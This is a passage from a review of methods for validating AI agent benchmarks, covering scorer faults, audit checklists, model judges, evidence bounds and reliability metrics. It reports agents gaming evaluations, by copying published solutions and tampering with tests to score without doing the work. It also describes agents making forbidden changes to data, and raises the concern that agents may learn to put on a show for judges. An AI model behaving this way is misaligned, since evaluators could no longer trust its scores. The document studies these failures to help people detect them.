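The other three use runs whose correct result is known. An agent that does nothing, or that says the right words without making the required changes, must fail. The reference solution and an answer with an accepted alternative spelling must both pass.

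Chen planted several versions of seven kinds of defect in the scorers for τ-bench's shop and airline and for an invented domain, giving 63 combinations. Of these, 57 behaved measurably differently from the sound scorer. The eight checks caught 54 of the 57, and a simpler set, which mostly compared verdicts and final states, caught 34. The full set took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long to run, but neither set needed model calls, so the extra time is small compared with the time it takes to run agents.

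All three misses involved a scorer that crashed without reporting the error. No check caught a scorer that was too lenient about numbers, such as one that accepted a required number when it appeared inside a longer one. Chen wrote both the defects and the checks, so 54 out of 57 isn't an estimate of what share of unknown defects the method would find.

The method also failed to transfer to AppWorld, a separately built benchmark, because an outside program couldn't reconstruct the correct final state from AppWorld's records. Builders who want others to test their scorer need to provide a way to create a fresh environment, load the reference result and call the scorer on it.

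A sound scorer may still leave out important behaviour. Chen also counted runs that collapsed, in which the agent sent at least five nearly empty replies in a row without calling a tool. One agent collapsed in 9.8 per cent of shop runs when its policy, tool descriptions and error messages were all in English. Translating only the tool descriptions into Chinese cut the collapse rate to 0.65 per cent and raised the success rate by 9.6 points, although the two sets of runs came from different periods. When the simulated user wrote in Chinese instead of English, the collapse rate rose from 6.5 to 13.2 per cent in the shop but fell from 9.7 to 4.3 per cent in the airline. Neither domain showed a clear change in overall success, so success rates alone would not have revealed these shifts.

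### Right answers by the wrong route

Shao and colleagues want a benchmark to have protocol validity, meaning that an agent can't earn the score without the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. The published sorting network in AutoLab broke this condition, even though the scorer correctly reported that the network worked. The audit by Shao and colleagues uses the records of a run to check whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the scorer gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden file but doesn't use its contents has not gained a misleading score.

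They group the shortcuts by what the benchmark exposes:

- an answer that is publicly available
- hidden material that the agent can read
- a predictable pattern in how the benchmark generates its tasks
- feedback that gradually reveals the answer
- a weakness in the scoring process

A model judge examines runs that may have a misleading score or similar fault, and a program then checks that the records the judge cites exist. Shao and colleagues applied this method to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The share of faulty runs ranged from zero, in five sets of runs, to 67.0 per cent in Frontier Science, a set of research questions. That last figure covers only the 494 of 960 runs that passed. In most of the faulty Frontier Science runs, the agent found the paper behind the question and copied its solution.

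These percentages aren't comparable across benchmarks. For five of them, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the audit covered runs that somebody had already picked out as suspicious. The 21.7 per cent for SWE-bench Verified is therefore the rate of shortcuts among suspicious runs, not among all runs. The detector also probably undercounts copying. On 53 human-labelled Frontier Science runs, 29 of the 31 it flagged were real cases of copying (a precision of 0.94), but it missed 9 of the 38 real cases (a recall of 0.76).

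To measure how much a shortcut is worth, Shao and colleagues define the Mislead gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. If an agent scores 0.9 after finding the answer and 0.5 after the builders remove it, G is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

The second number is hard to get. An agent that copied an answer might have solved the task anyway, so evaluators need a comparison score, for example from rerunning the agent with the shortcut removed or rescoring its work after repairing the scorer. Shao and colleagues had a usable comparison in only five cases, where G ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most extreme case, a benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission. These cases show how much a shortcut can distort a score, but their values are not typical.

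The comparison behind the smallest gap is also weaker than the formula suggests. Frontier Science runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the other runs averaged 0.403. The agents' behaviour determined which group a run fell into, because nobody randomly blocked access to the papers. If agents find papers more easily on some questions, or if more persistent runs score better anyway, part of the gap has a cause other than access to the paper.

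In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) describe a cleaner way to get a comparison score. They ran agents under three conditions on the same questions, which required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. In the first condition, the agent had only the information the benchmark was meant to provide. In the second, they added a document containing the correct answer, and in the third, they added the same document with a wrong answer in its place.

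Adding the correct answer raised success by 11.3 to 18.0 points across three models. Success was also 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct document than with a wrong one of the same form, so the gain depended on the answer itself and not just on having an extra document. The added answers also obscured a difference between two models. The larger one led by 5.0 points under the intended conditions but trailed by 0.6 points, well within the uncertainty, when both could find the answers. Luo and Peng planted the documents themselves, so their results don't measure how often agents come across answers in practice.

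### When the record is incomplete

Sometimes nobody can tell from the stored record whether the agent succeeded. The harness might not have saved the final database, for instance. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, propose giving each completed run one of three labels. It gets Evidence Pass if the record supports the benchmark's claim, Evidence Fail if the record contradicts it, and Unknown if the record can't settle the matter. With P passes, U unknowns and N runs in total, the benchmark reports a range:

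[P/N, (P + U)/N]

The lower bound on the success rate counts every unknown as a failure, and the upper bound counts every unknown as a success. If 100 runs produce 60 passes, 25 fails and 15 unknowns, the lower bound is 60/100 and the upper bound is (60 + 15)/100. The success rate on these runs is therefore between 60 and 75 per cent, as long as the 85 pass and fail labels are correct.

This range differs from a confidence interval, which reflects how the result might have changed with another sample of tasks or runs and usually narrows as the sample grows. The evidence bounds will stay 15 points apart if the airline doubles the number of runs but keeps losing the same share of databases. The airline has to save better records to narrow them. A claim about future customers would need to account for both kinds of uncertainty.

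Leaving out the unknowns gives 60/85, or 70.6 per cent. Gao (2026), in *AGENTEVAL*, defines this decided-only rate together with its coverage, here 85 per cent, and notes that the rate depends on which runs remain decidable. If the database is more likely to go missing when an agent has damaged it, 70.6 per cent will be too high.

Gao also separates unknown runs from invalid ones, such as runs that broke off halfway or records from a different version of the test. In one of Gao's experiments, 30 complete runs produced 23 passes, 2 fails and 5 unknowns, which would give bounds of 77 and 93 per cent on the pass rate. But in the five unknown runs, the agent never received the reply that would have determined what it should do. More evidence wouldn't show whether it had succeeded, because the task didn't define success without that reply. It is better to report such runs separately than to treat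 them as hidden passes or fails.

*AGIBenchmark* set similar rules in advance. A run that uses up its budget counts as a failure. If the scorer can't decide on a run even after a rerun to repair a technical fault, the paper reports lower and upper bounds on the score. None of the 1,080 runs remained undecided, so both bounds equalled the ordinary score. However, a comparison with a second scorer changed the treatment of three outcomes, which suggests that verdicts need checking even when none are missing.

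Evidence bounds can't correct false evidence. In Chen's faulty set-up, the database looked complete and showed the right result, so an auditor who trusted it would have found no unknowns and confirmed the inflated score. Comparing the database with the agent's tool calls could have exposed the conflict. Chen reports that Gao and Zhou audited 300 records from τ³-bench's shop and found 24 in which the score and the recorded actions disagreed, and only one that lacked the final state.

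### Model judges and changing agents

The main model judge in Im's τ²-bench study was consistent with itself but often disagreed with the benchmark's scorer, so consistency is poor evidence that a judge is correct. Part of the disagreement arises because "success" covers several things. Im's human labellers judged separately whether the agent did the task, followed the policy, and was right to change or not change the data. A single pass or fail combines these, and different scorers may measure different ones.

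A judge also needs the right evidence. Im tried adding checks that could block an agent before it changed the database. Without the checks, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1 per cent of runs, and adding them did not significantly reduce that rate. In the runs Im traced, the checks rejected valid requests because they relied on a summary that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. A better model probably wouldn't have helped much without that information.

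Even a judge that has passed a careful test may become less accurate when the agents change. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, kept three judges fixed and compared their verdicts with test results for 35 coding agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. The agents formed 20 pairs of older and newer versions, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. In 32 of these, the judge's error rates shifted detectably between versions in a way that affected the comparison. In eight, the judge's verdicts appeared to establish an improvement that the test results could not establish.

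Yet the judges ranked the agents in roughly the right order overall, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. So a judge can be good enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one and still mislead a team deciding whether to release its next version.

The judges accepted more failed patches from more capable agents, even after Li controlled for the issue each patch addressed. A later check on eight configurations of another agent found the same pattern. The likely reason is that a more capable agent's wrong patches look more plausible. But the judges' verdicts were compared with the results of the projects' tests, which are sometimes wrong too. If more capable agents more often write good patches that the tests wrongly reject, some of the judges' apparent errors would be correct verdicts. People haven't yet reviewed the patches independently, so it is hard to know how much this affects the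 result.

A natural response is to measure the judge's errors on the old agent and correct for them on the new one. Let p be the true success rate, TPR the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and FPR the share of failed runs that it passes. The judge then reports a success rate of

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

and an evaluator who knows the error rates can recover the true rate:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

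Suppose both versions of an agent succeed 60 per cent of the time, and the judge passes 90 per cent of successful runs from each. It passes 30 per cent of the old version's failures but 40 per cent of the new version's, because they look more convincing. The measured success rates are then 66 per cent for the old version and 70 per cent for the new one, a false improvement of 4 points. If the evaluator corrects both figures with the old version's error rates, the old version gets its true rate of 60 per cent, but the new one gets (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or about 66.7 per cent. The correction therefore increases the false improvement to about 6.7 points.

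The same thing happened in Li's data, where reusing the old calibration raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase comes from noise in estimating the judge's error rates on limited data, which the formula also magnifies.

Li recommends labelling current outputs from both versions on the same tasks. The judge's verdicts can supplement these labels but save little work. With 80 labelled tasks, using the judge narrowed the uncertainty interval by only 5 per cent. For a close release decision, the evaluator therefore still needs most of the labels.

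A judge that disagrees with a benchmark's score isn't always wrong. On τ-bench, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the score ignores. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the claim being tested covers procedure as well as the final state. The choice of labels can matter as much as the choice of judge, since a leaderboard can have different winners depending on whether experts or models supplied the labels.

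### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from the faults they found, earlier reports and their own experience. It has three parts. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. Under the third part, on reporting, builders should publish their data and harness, say what they want to measure, explain known weaknesses and estimate their effects, and give statistical uncertainty and suitable baselines.

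The ten task items cover tools, the environment and the implementation. For example, builders should state software versions, clear old data between tasks, keep the answers away from the agent and write a program that solves each task automatically. They should also investigate odd results from trial runs, such as agents that always fail easy tasks. The outcome items depend on the scoring method. Text matching must accept equivalent wording and reject answers that negate the correct one. A state check must allow every correct final state and detect unwanted changes elsewhere.

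Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and none met every reporting item. They also used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications, and reduced the overestimate of agents' success rate by 33 percentage points. For one kind of attack, the scorer had searched a log for a command without checking whether the command had taken effect. For another, the team found a shortcut in the test environment after agents kept passing in trial runs.

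The checklist would catch some of the faults in this section more reliably than others:

| Fault | Most relevant items | Would they catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting valid work | Accept equivalent answers and all correct final states; solve each task automatically; freeze the environment | Usually, including the missing battery and the changed websites |
| Accepting invalid work | Prevent success by guessing; cover edge cases; check for unwanted changes | Usually, if the builders try bad submissions as well as good ones |
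| Corrupting the state | Clear old data before each new task | Not directly, because Chen's error arose within a single run |
| Crediting a shortcut | Keep agents away from the answers; guard against contamination | Yes for readable answer files, less reliably for published solutions |
| Changing errors in a model judge | Show that the judge is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people | Only if the builders repeat the test for new agents |

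A do-nothing agent would have exposed the fault in Chen's harness on any task that requires a change to the database, if the evaluators scored it through the same harness as the real agents. An automatic solver wouldn't have exposed it, because the correct solution passed both before and after the repair. Builders could add the do-nothing test, together with Chen's checks on state, with little effort.

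Zhu and colleagues gave one point for each item a benchmark satisfied and averaged the points within each part. The average is a reasonable summary of the audit, but it doesn't reflect how serious each fault is. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could tamper with the tests and score 100 per cent without doing the work. A fault like that can make every score meaningless even if the benchmark satisfies all the other items, so readers need to see the result for each item.

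*Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows how builders can use the checklist. Its agents try to improve published machine-learning methods without access to the final test data. A separate evaluation agent computes the score with the benchmark's standard program instead of any code the first agent wrote, and an auditing agent checks each trajectory for attempts to game the evaluation. The builders checked the auditing agent against human judgment. They also ran the tasks on unmodified code first and closed the shortcuts this exposed. They name the lack of a human-researcher baseline as the main remaining gap. This is still a self-assessment, which an outside group could test by submitting deliberately bad work and unusual but correct work to see which passes.

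## Making the choices in metrics visible

Even when a scorer makes no mistakes, builders have to decide which of its results to count and how to combine them. One way to avoid these choices is to count only task success. Xuan and colleagues take seriously the argument that most people agree on what it means to finish a task, while measures of process, communication or risk depend on contestable ideas about good work. By this argument, scoring trajectories could make results harder to compare and make value judgments look objective.

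Every metric involves choices. A benchmark that scores only success treats all successful runs as equal, even one in which an airline agent reads out a stranger's address. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar criticism of how accuracy treats failures. An agent that returns results in the wrong format scores 0, the same as one that deletes a production database.

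The reply shows that success-only scoring isn't neutral, but not that process measures are equally dependable. Treating all successes as equal is a single choice that anyone can find in the scoring rule. Grading an agent's clarity takes several choices (who judges, what counts as clear, how much clarity counts towards the score), and two careful graders may still disagree. Treating successes as equal is also right when the claim is only about completed tasks.

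Xuan and colleagues propose tying process measures, where possible, to events anyone can check in the record, such as failed tool calls, constraint violations or actions the agent undid. This removes most disagreement about what happened, but people can still disagree about whether it was good. For example, an agent that looks up the fare rules twice before charging a customer could be seen as wasteful or careful.

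It also leaves open which events to count. Cao and colleagues measured several kinds of efficiency for three models on τ-bench, and a report could truthfully call any of the three the most efficient, depending on the measure. Mistral-Large-3 finished fastest but used the most turns and tokens in the shop tasks. Kimi-K2-Thinking made the fewest tool calls. GPT-5 took four to five times as long as the other two, but a model judge rated it best at avoiding redundant and irrelevant calls.

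### Putting a price on violations

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 airline tasks. Agent A succeeds at 80 but breaks a rule in 12 of those runs, for example by changing a booking without the passenger's consent. Agent B succeeds at 74 and breaks a rule in one. A simple way to combine the counts is

score = successes − w × violations

where w is the number of successes that one violation cancels out. A scores 80 − 12w and B scores 74 − w, so they tie when 6 = 11w, or w = 6/11 (about 0.55).

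| Rule | w | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 0 | 80 | 74 | A |
| Light penalty | 0.25 | 77 | 73.75 | A |
| Clean successes only | 1 | 68 | 73 | B |
| Heavy penalty | 2 | 56 | 72 | B |

Success-only scoring sets w, the penalty for a violation, to 0, so builders who use it have chosen a weight too. No weight suits everyone. An airline that pays compensation for every unauthorised change might set w at 5, while a travel agency whose staff check each booking before it goes through might set it near 0.

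Using the formula also requires deciding whether to count violations in failed runs, which the example has so far left out. If B also breaks the rule in 10 of its 26 failures, and A in none of its 20, the violation counts become 12 for A and 11 for B. The scores are then 80 − 12w and 74 − 11w, and A stays ahead until w reaches 6. B still has more clean successes, 73 to 68, because violations in failed runs don't affect that count. An airline would probably want to know about those violations, since a passenger whose booking the agent changed without asking has a grievance whether or not the agent finished the task.

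Another choice is how to treat violations of different severity. Cao and colleagues argue that a working system would have to reject any success that contains a violation. That rule is sensible for an unauthorised refund but harsh for an unanswered question.

Some of these choices can be part of the definition of success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks in areas such as insurance and hotel bookings. A run succeeds only if it passes every check, and the checks cover unwanted changes to the records as well as the required ones. An agent that updates the right insurance claim but also alters somebody else's therefore fails. A scorer that checked only for the right update would count that run as a success, and the damage would appear only in a separate risk measure, if there was one.

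### Reporting outcome, process and risk separately

Xuan and colleagues recommend reporting what the agent achieved separately from how it got there and what risks it created. They accept a combined score for ranking, provided its parts appear beside it. For agents A and B, this means publishing 80 successes with 12 violations and 74 successes with one. Readers can then decide how much weight to give violations, which they couldn't do with only the clean successes, 68 and 73, because the four original counts can't be recovered from those.

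Reporting metrics separately lets developers advertise whichever number makes their agent look best, and it gives buyers no rule for choosing between agents. A benchmark builder can address both problems by naming one headline rule, explaining why they chose it, and stating the weight at which the leader changes. A statement such as "A leads unless a violation counts for more than 0.55 of a success" is short enough for a leaderboard.

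Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, calculates a switching point of this kind for cost, using public τ²-bench records. The rule is

utility = success rate − λ × cost per run in dollars

Among four agents with comparable records, the one built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads until λ reaches 0.0514, when the one built on o4-mini overtakes it. Since 1/0.0514 is about 19.5, o4-mini is the better buy for anyone who values a completed task at less than about $19.50. The models are old and their prices are out of date, but a buyer can understand a figure like $19.50 without knowing anything about the benchmark.

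### Several attempts at the same task

Builders who run each task several times need a rule for combining the attempts. Two common rules have confusingly similar names. pass^k, the measure from τ-bench, is the chance that all k attempts succeed, while pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If an agent has probability p of succeeding at a task, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

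pass^k = p^k

and the benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Compare two agents that both succeed in 80 per cent of attempts overall. The even agent has an 80 per cent chance at every task. The uneven agent always succeeds at half the tasks and has a 60 per cent chance at each of the others. With k = 4:

| Measure | Even agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
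| pass@4 | 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8% | (1 + 1 − 0.4⁴)/2 = 98.7% |
| pass^4 | 0.8⁴ = 41.0% | (1 + 0.6⁴)/2 = 56.5% |

The even agent is slightly ahead on pass@4, but the uneven agent is well ahead on pass^4 because all its failures are in half the tasks and it succeeds every time on the other half. According to Princeton University's comment, this matters in practice because an operator can fix the problem or send the failing tasks to a person if they are a fixed, identifiable set, but not if the failures vary from one run to the next.

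pass@k suits work where somebody can check the attempts and keep a good one, as when a project's tests pick out a working patch. pass^k suits work where every attempt has consequences, such as issuing refunds. Neither is the chance that a single customer gets good service, which is just the average success rate.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current agent, and neither predicts nor limits what the agent could do after more training. A high pass@k therefore doesn't show that training will turn occasional successes into regular ones.

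Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both quantities from n attempts, of which c succeeded. The usual estimators consider every group of k attempts that one could draw from the n:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. *WRIT* (2026), which trains customer-facing agents, runs each task four times and reports pass^4, so its estimate is the share of tasks that the agent completed all four times.

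The estimator of pass^k is correct on average, but for a single task its estimates vary widely when n is close to k. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent with 8 successes in 10 attempts. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight attempts has no failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 per cent. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That is too low if the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent, because 0.8⁸ is about 17 per cent. Nine successes would have given an estimate of 20 per cent, and ten would have given 100 per cent. Averaging over hundreds of tasks reduces this variation.

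Real agents resemble the uneven agent more than the even one. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of their tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 per cent of attempts, and its pass^20 was 47.5 per cent. An agent with a 66.5 per cent chance at every task would almost never succeed 20 times in a row (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03 per cent), so Opus's failures must be mostly on particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@20 of 89.4 per cent and a pass^20 of 10.9 per cent. Its developer could therefore say that it can do nearly nine tasks in ten, while a critic could say that it does only about one in ten reliably. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports pass@3, pass@1 and pass^3 side by side, and finds that scores typically fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3.

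Evaluators can also use a familiar metric name for a different calculation. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the effect of counting unit tests as attempts. Two agents each submit one program. The first passes 4 of 10 tests and the second passes 2 of 5, so both pass 40 per cent. The formula for pass@5 gives the first agent 1 − 6/252, or 97.6 per cent. It gives the second agent 100 per cent, because any group of five tests must include one that passed. Neither figure is a valid pass@5, since each agent made only one attempt, and the second agent scores higher only because its program had fewer tests.

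Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

### What a leaderboard score estimates

An estimand is the quantity a score is meant to estimate, and the same score can be used to estimate more than one. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance on the wider population of similar questions. The best estimate may be nearly the same for both, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because another sample of questions might have been harder. One model can therefore clearly outperform another on the benchmark without clear evidence that it would do so on similar questions.

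Huang applies this idea to agent leaderboards, where people usually take a higher rank to mean a better agent. A comparison then depends on the mix of tasks, who or what assigned success, and how big a difference matters. Changing the mix is a matter of reweighting. If an agent's success rate on group x of the tasks is p(x), and the reader wants that group to have weight π(x), the reweighted score is

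Σ π(x) p(x)

SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues from 12 software projects, and some projects supply many more issues than others. The usual score counts every issue equally. Huang also calculates a score that counts every project equally, which is reasonable for estimating how an agent would do on a typical project. One agent built on Claude 4.5 Opus scored 79.2 per cent on the usual measure and 76.8 per cent on the reweighted one. TRAE, an agent using a Doubao model, scored 78.8 and 78.0 per cent. Reweighting reverses their order, but the original lead was two issues out of 500, and both reweighted scores have uncertainty intervals about 15 points wide.

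Huang then compares all 45 pairs among the top ten agents. A lead counts as stable only if its 95 per cent interval excludes zero and the reweighted gap is at least 2 points. By this standard, five pairs are stable, one depends on the choice of weights, and 39 are "underpowered". With 45 comparisons, some will look clear by luck, and a stricter interval that allows for this leaves no pair settled.

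The result partly reflects Huang's choices. Equal project weights give a project with few issues as much influence as a large one, which makes the scores noisier, and the 2-point margin is a convention. A reader interested only in these 500 issues could accept the published order. But people who cite a leaderboard are usually interested in other software, and for them the top ten is close to a tie.

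Huang's sign-flip radius measures how much the task mix would have to change before the leading agent lost its lead. Suppose agent A leads by 10 points on web tasks, which make up 70 per cent of a benchmark, and trails by 10 points on database tasks, which make up the other 30 per cent. A's overall lead is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points, and it disappears when the mix reaches 50:50. That change takes 0.2 of the weight from web tasks and adds 0.2 to database tasks, so the radius is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If A led on both kinds of task, no reweighting could reverse the order and the radius would be infinite. The radius doesn't measure how likely such a change is, so a buyer still has to compare it with how far the mix of work they expect differs from the benchmark's.

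Huang's other cases concern the choice of labels and the rule for repeated attempts. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs, expert labels make Claude 3.7 Sonnet the best of four agents, while labels from GPT-4o-mini make GPT-4o the best. Even apart from any errors by the judge, the two sets of labels define different estimands, and a leaderboard that uses the model's labels ranks agents by that model's judgements. One of the four agents also had no runs on one group of tasks, so reweighting could not give a fair comparison across the whole set. On τ²-bench, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points.

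### A ranking that hardly moved

Hidden choices don't always matter much. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe the Game Arena leaderboard run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, in which 39 models play ten games, from chess to poker and bargaining. The leaderboard gives each model i a strength γᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

and weights the records so that each game has the same total influence. There are plenty of other defensible rules, and the team tried six. They gave equal weight to each pair of models or to each category of game, averaged win probabilities, win rates or ranks across games, and pooled every match without weights.

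Of the 741 pairs of models, only 20 to 31 changed order. The largest move by any model was three to five places, depending on the rule. Five of the six alternatives kept the same top four, and the sixth moved GPT-6 Astra from fourth to fifth. Kendall's τ between the rankings was 0.92 to 0.95.

This is partly because there are 147,015 matches and large differences between the strongest and weakest models. The six rules also combine the same wins, draws and losses. None of them adds a new consideration such as cost or rule-breaking, and adding one is what changed the winner between agents A and B. Neighbouring models are still hard to separate, as on SWE-bench. The uncertainty interval for the difference excludes zero in only 11 of the 38 neighbouring pairs.

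The same leaderboard was more sensitive to the harness than to the averaging rule. Between two releases, eight of the original 23 models got an updated harness and the other 15 stayed as they were. Across all 23 models, 34 of 253 pairs (about 13 per cent) changed order, compared with at most 4 per cent under the alternative averaging rules. Among the 15 unchanged models, two of 105 pairs changed order. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 rating points with the new harness.

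A stable overall ranking can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same rating in the first release (247 and 243). Across four board games, Opus won 54 matches, drew one and lost 13. At poker, Sol won by 118 to 82, and it also led in bargaining. Someone who wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers should look at the bargaining results rather than the overall rating.

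Plomecka and colleagues list the models for which no other model is both cheaper and stronger (the Pareto frontier). Six of the 39 models qualify. The strongest of these costs about 28 cents a turn and the cheapest 0.13 cents. The list narrows the choice without weighting cost against performance, although a buyer eventually has to do so.

### Measuring reliability

Average success leaves out much of what people mean by a reliable agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and define twelve metrics for them:

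| Dimension | What the evaluator compares | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs under the same conditions | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Success with and without a disturbance | Technical faults, altered tool formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its results | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
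| Safety | The run and a list of constraints | Share of runs without violations, severity of violations |

The metrics are meant to be independent of how capable the agent is. For outcome consistency, the evaluator runs each task K times, finds the success rate p̂, and averages

(2p̂ − 1)²

over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds gets 1, and so does one that always fails. With enough runs, the even agent from the earlier example gets 0.6² = 0.36 and the uneven one gets (1 + 0.2²)/2 = 0.52.

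The number of runs per task, K, also affects this metric. With one run, p̂ can only be 0 or 1, so every agent gets a perfect score. With the five runs that Rabanser and colleagues use, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2, although its score would approach 0 as K grew. Evaluators should therefore compare consistency scores only when K is the same.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. This gives the three dimensions equal weight, but not the individual metrics. The Brier score makes up a third of the total because it is the only metric in predictability, while outcome consistency, one of three parts of its dimension, makes up a ninth. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that these design choices are subjective and advise people to look at the individual metrics that matter for their use. They also point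 out that taking the same steps every time is useful for auditing but may be undesirable in creative tasks.

They keep safety out of the average, because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would still get a high score. This is a good reason, but their safety score has a similar weakness:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

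A low-severity violation has weight 0.25 and a high-severity one has weight 1. An agent that commits one high-severity violation in 100 runs therefore gets the same safety score as an agent that commits four low-severity ones, since 1 − 0.01 × 1 and 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 both equal 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues publish the violations by severity for τ-bench, and those counts are a better guide for a reader who cares about disasters.

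They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 26 checked τ-bench tasks and the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They used one scaffold per benchmark and a model judge to identify safety violations, so other set-ups could give different profiles. But the finding that accuracy and consistency can change separately is hard to dismiss, because it comes from rerunning the same tasks.

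### Recovery from planted faults

Xuan and colleagues want benchmarks to routinely include ambiguity, misleading feedback, partial failures and changing conditions, because an agent may look excellent when nothing goes wrong.

A harness can make agents' recovery rates comparable by planting the same fault at the same point in every agent's run. If a benchmark instead measures how many of their own mistakes agents repair, each agent faces different problems. Suppose one agent makes 40 easy mistakes and repairs 30, while another makes four hard ones and repairs one. The first has the higher recovery rate, at 75 per cent compared with 25 per cent, but it leaves ten mistakes unrepaired, while the second leaves three.

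Rabanser and colleagues inject faults with a probability of 0.2, including failed logins and broken tool calls, and calculate

fault robustness = min(success rate with faults / success rate without faults, 1)

Most models scored close to the maximum. Surprisingly, many lost more when the instructions were reworded than when technical faults were planted. These faults may have been too easy, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that their disturbances are only a subset of those that agents meet in practice.

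This measure divides an agent's success rate with faults by its rate without them, so it can favour a weak agent. An agent that falls from 40 to 38 per cent gets 0.95, and one that falls from 90 to 81 per cent gets 0.90, though the second is more than twice as successful with the faults present. Publishing both success rates avoids this problem. The ratio also doesn't distinguish an agent that noticed a fault and worked around it from one that didn't need the affected call.

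To measure recovery itself, an evaluator has to follow a particular fault. For an airline agent, the harness could let a payment go through but return a timeout message. A good agent checks the booking before it tries again, and a careless one charges the passenger twice. The evaluator can then report, for the runs in which the fault occurred:

- the share that ended with one booking and one payment (outcome)
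- how many extra calls the agent needed (process)
- how many passengers it charged twice, even if it refunded them later (risk).

Choosing the mix of faults in a test also means choosing what the test measures. An agent that handles timeouts well but accepts false information from a tool will score higher when most of the faults are timeouts than when most are false tool outputs. Builders should publish a rate for each kind of fault and explain why they included that kind.

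### Does scoring the trajectory reward show?

If agents get credit for how they work, developers may train them to look as if they are working well. Xuan and colleagues mention long plans, staged self-corrections and explanations written to please the judge. An agent could learn all of these without getting better at the task.

One proposal is to score what the agent does and ignore how thoughtful it sounds. Recovery then means repairing a fault that the evaluator planted, so an agent gets no credit for announcing that it will double-check or for fixing a mistake it made on purpose. Efficiency means taking few unnecessary actions, regardless of message length. Safety means committing few violations, regardless of what the agent says about safety.

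This deals with the crudest kinds of show, but agents can adapt to behavioural measures too. If a benchmark rewards fewer tool calls, an agent can skip the lookup that would have caught a mistake. An agent can also adapt its stated confidence. If it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and always reports 80 per cent confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which runs to check. The discrimination metric used by Rabanser and colleagues detects this problem by measuring whether successes get higher confidence than failures. They found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA did not, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Pairing measures in this way makes them harder to game. The number of tool calls is naturally paired with the number of errors that a lookup would have prevented.

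The answer works least well when the agent's messages are themselves what is being evaluated. A person or a model has to read the messages to judge whether the agent explained a refund clearly or was honest about what it didn't know. An evaluator can replace part of that judgment by testing the effect of the messages, for example by asking the customer afterwards how much money will come back and when. A simulated customer may understand explanations that would confuse a real one, so at least some of the customers should be people if the evaluation is meant to support claims about clarity.

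## Committing to choices before seeing results

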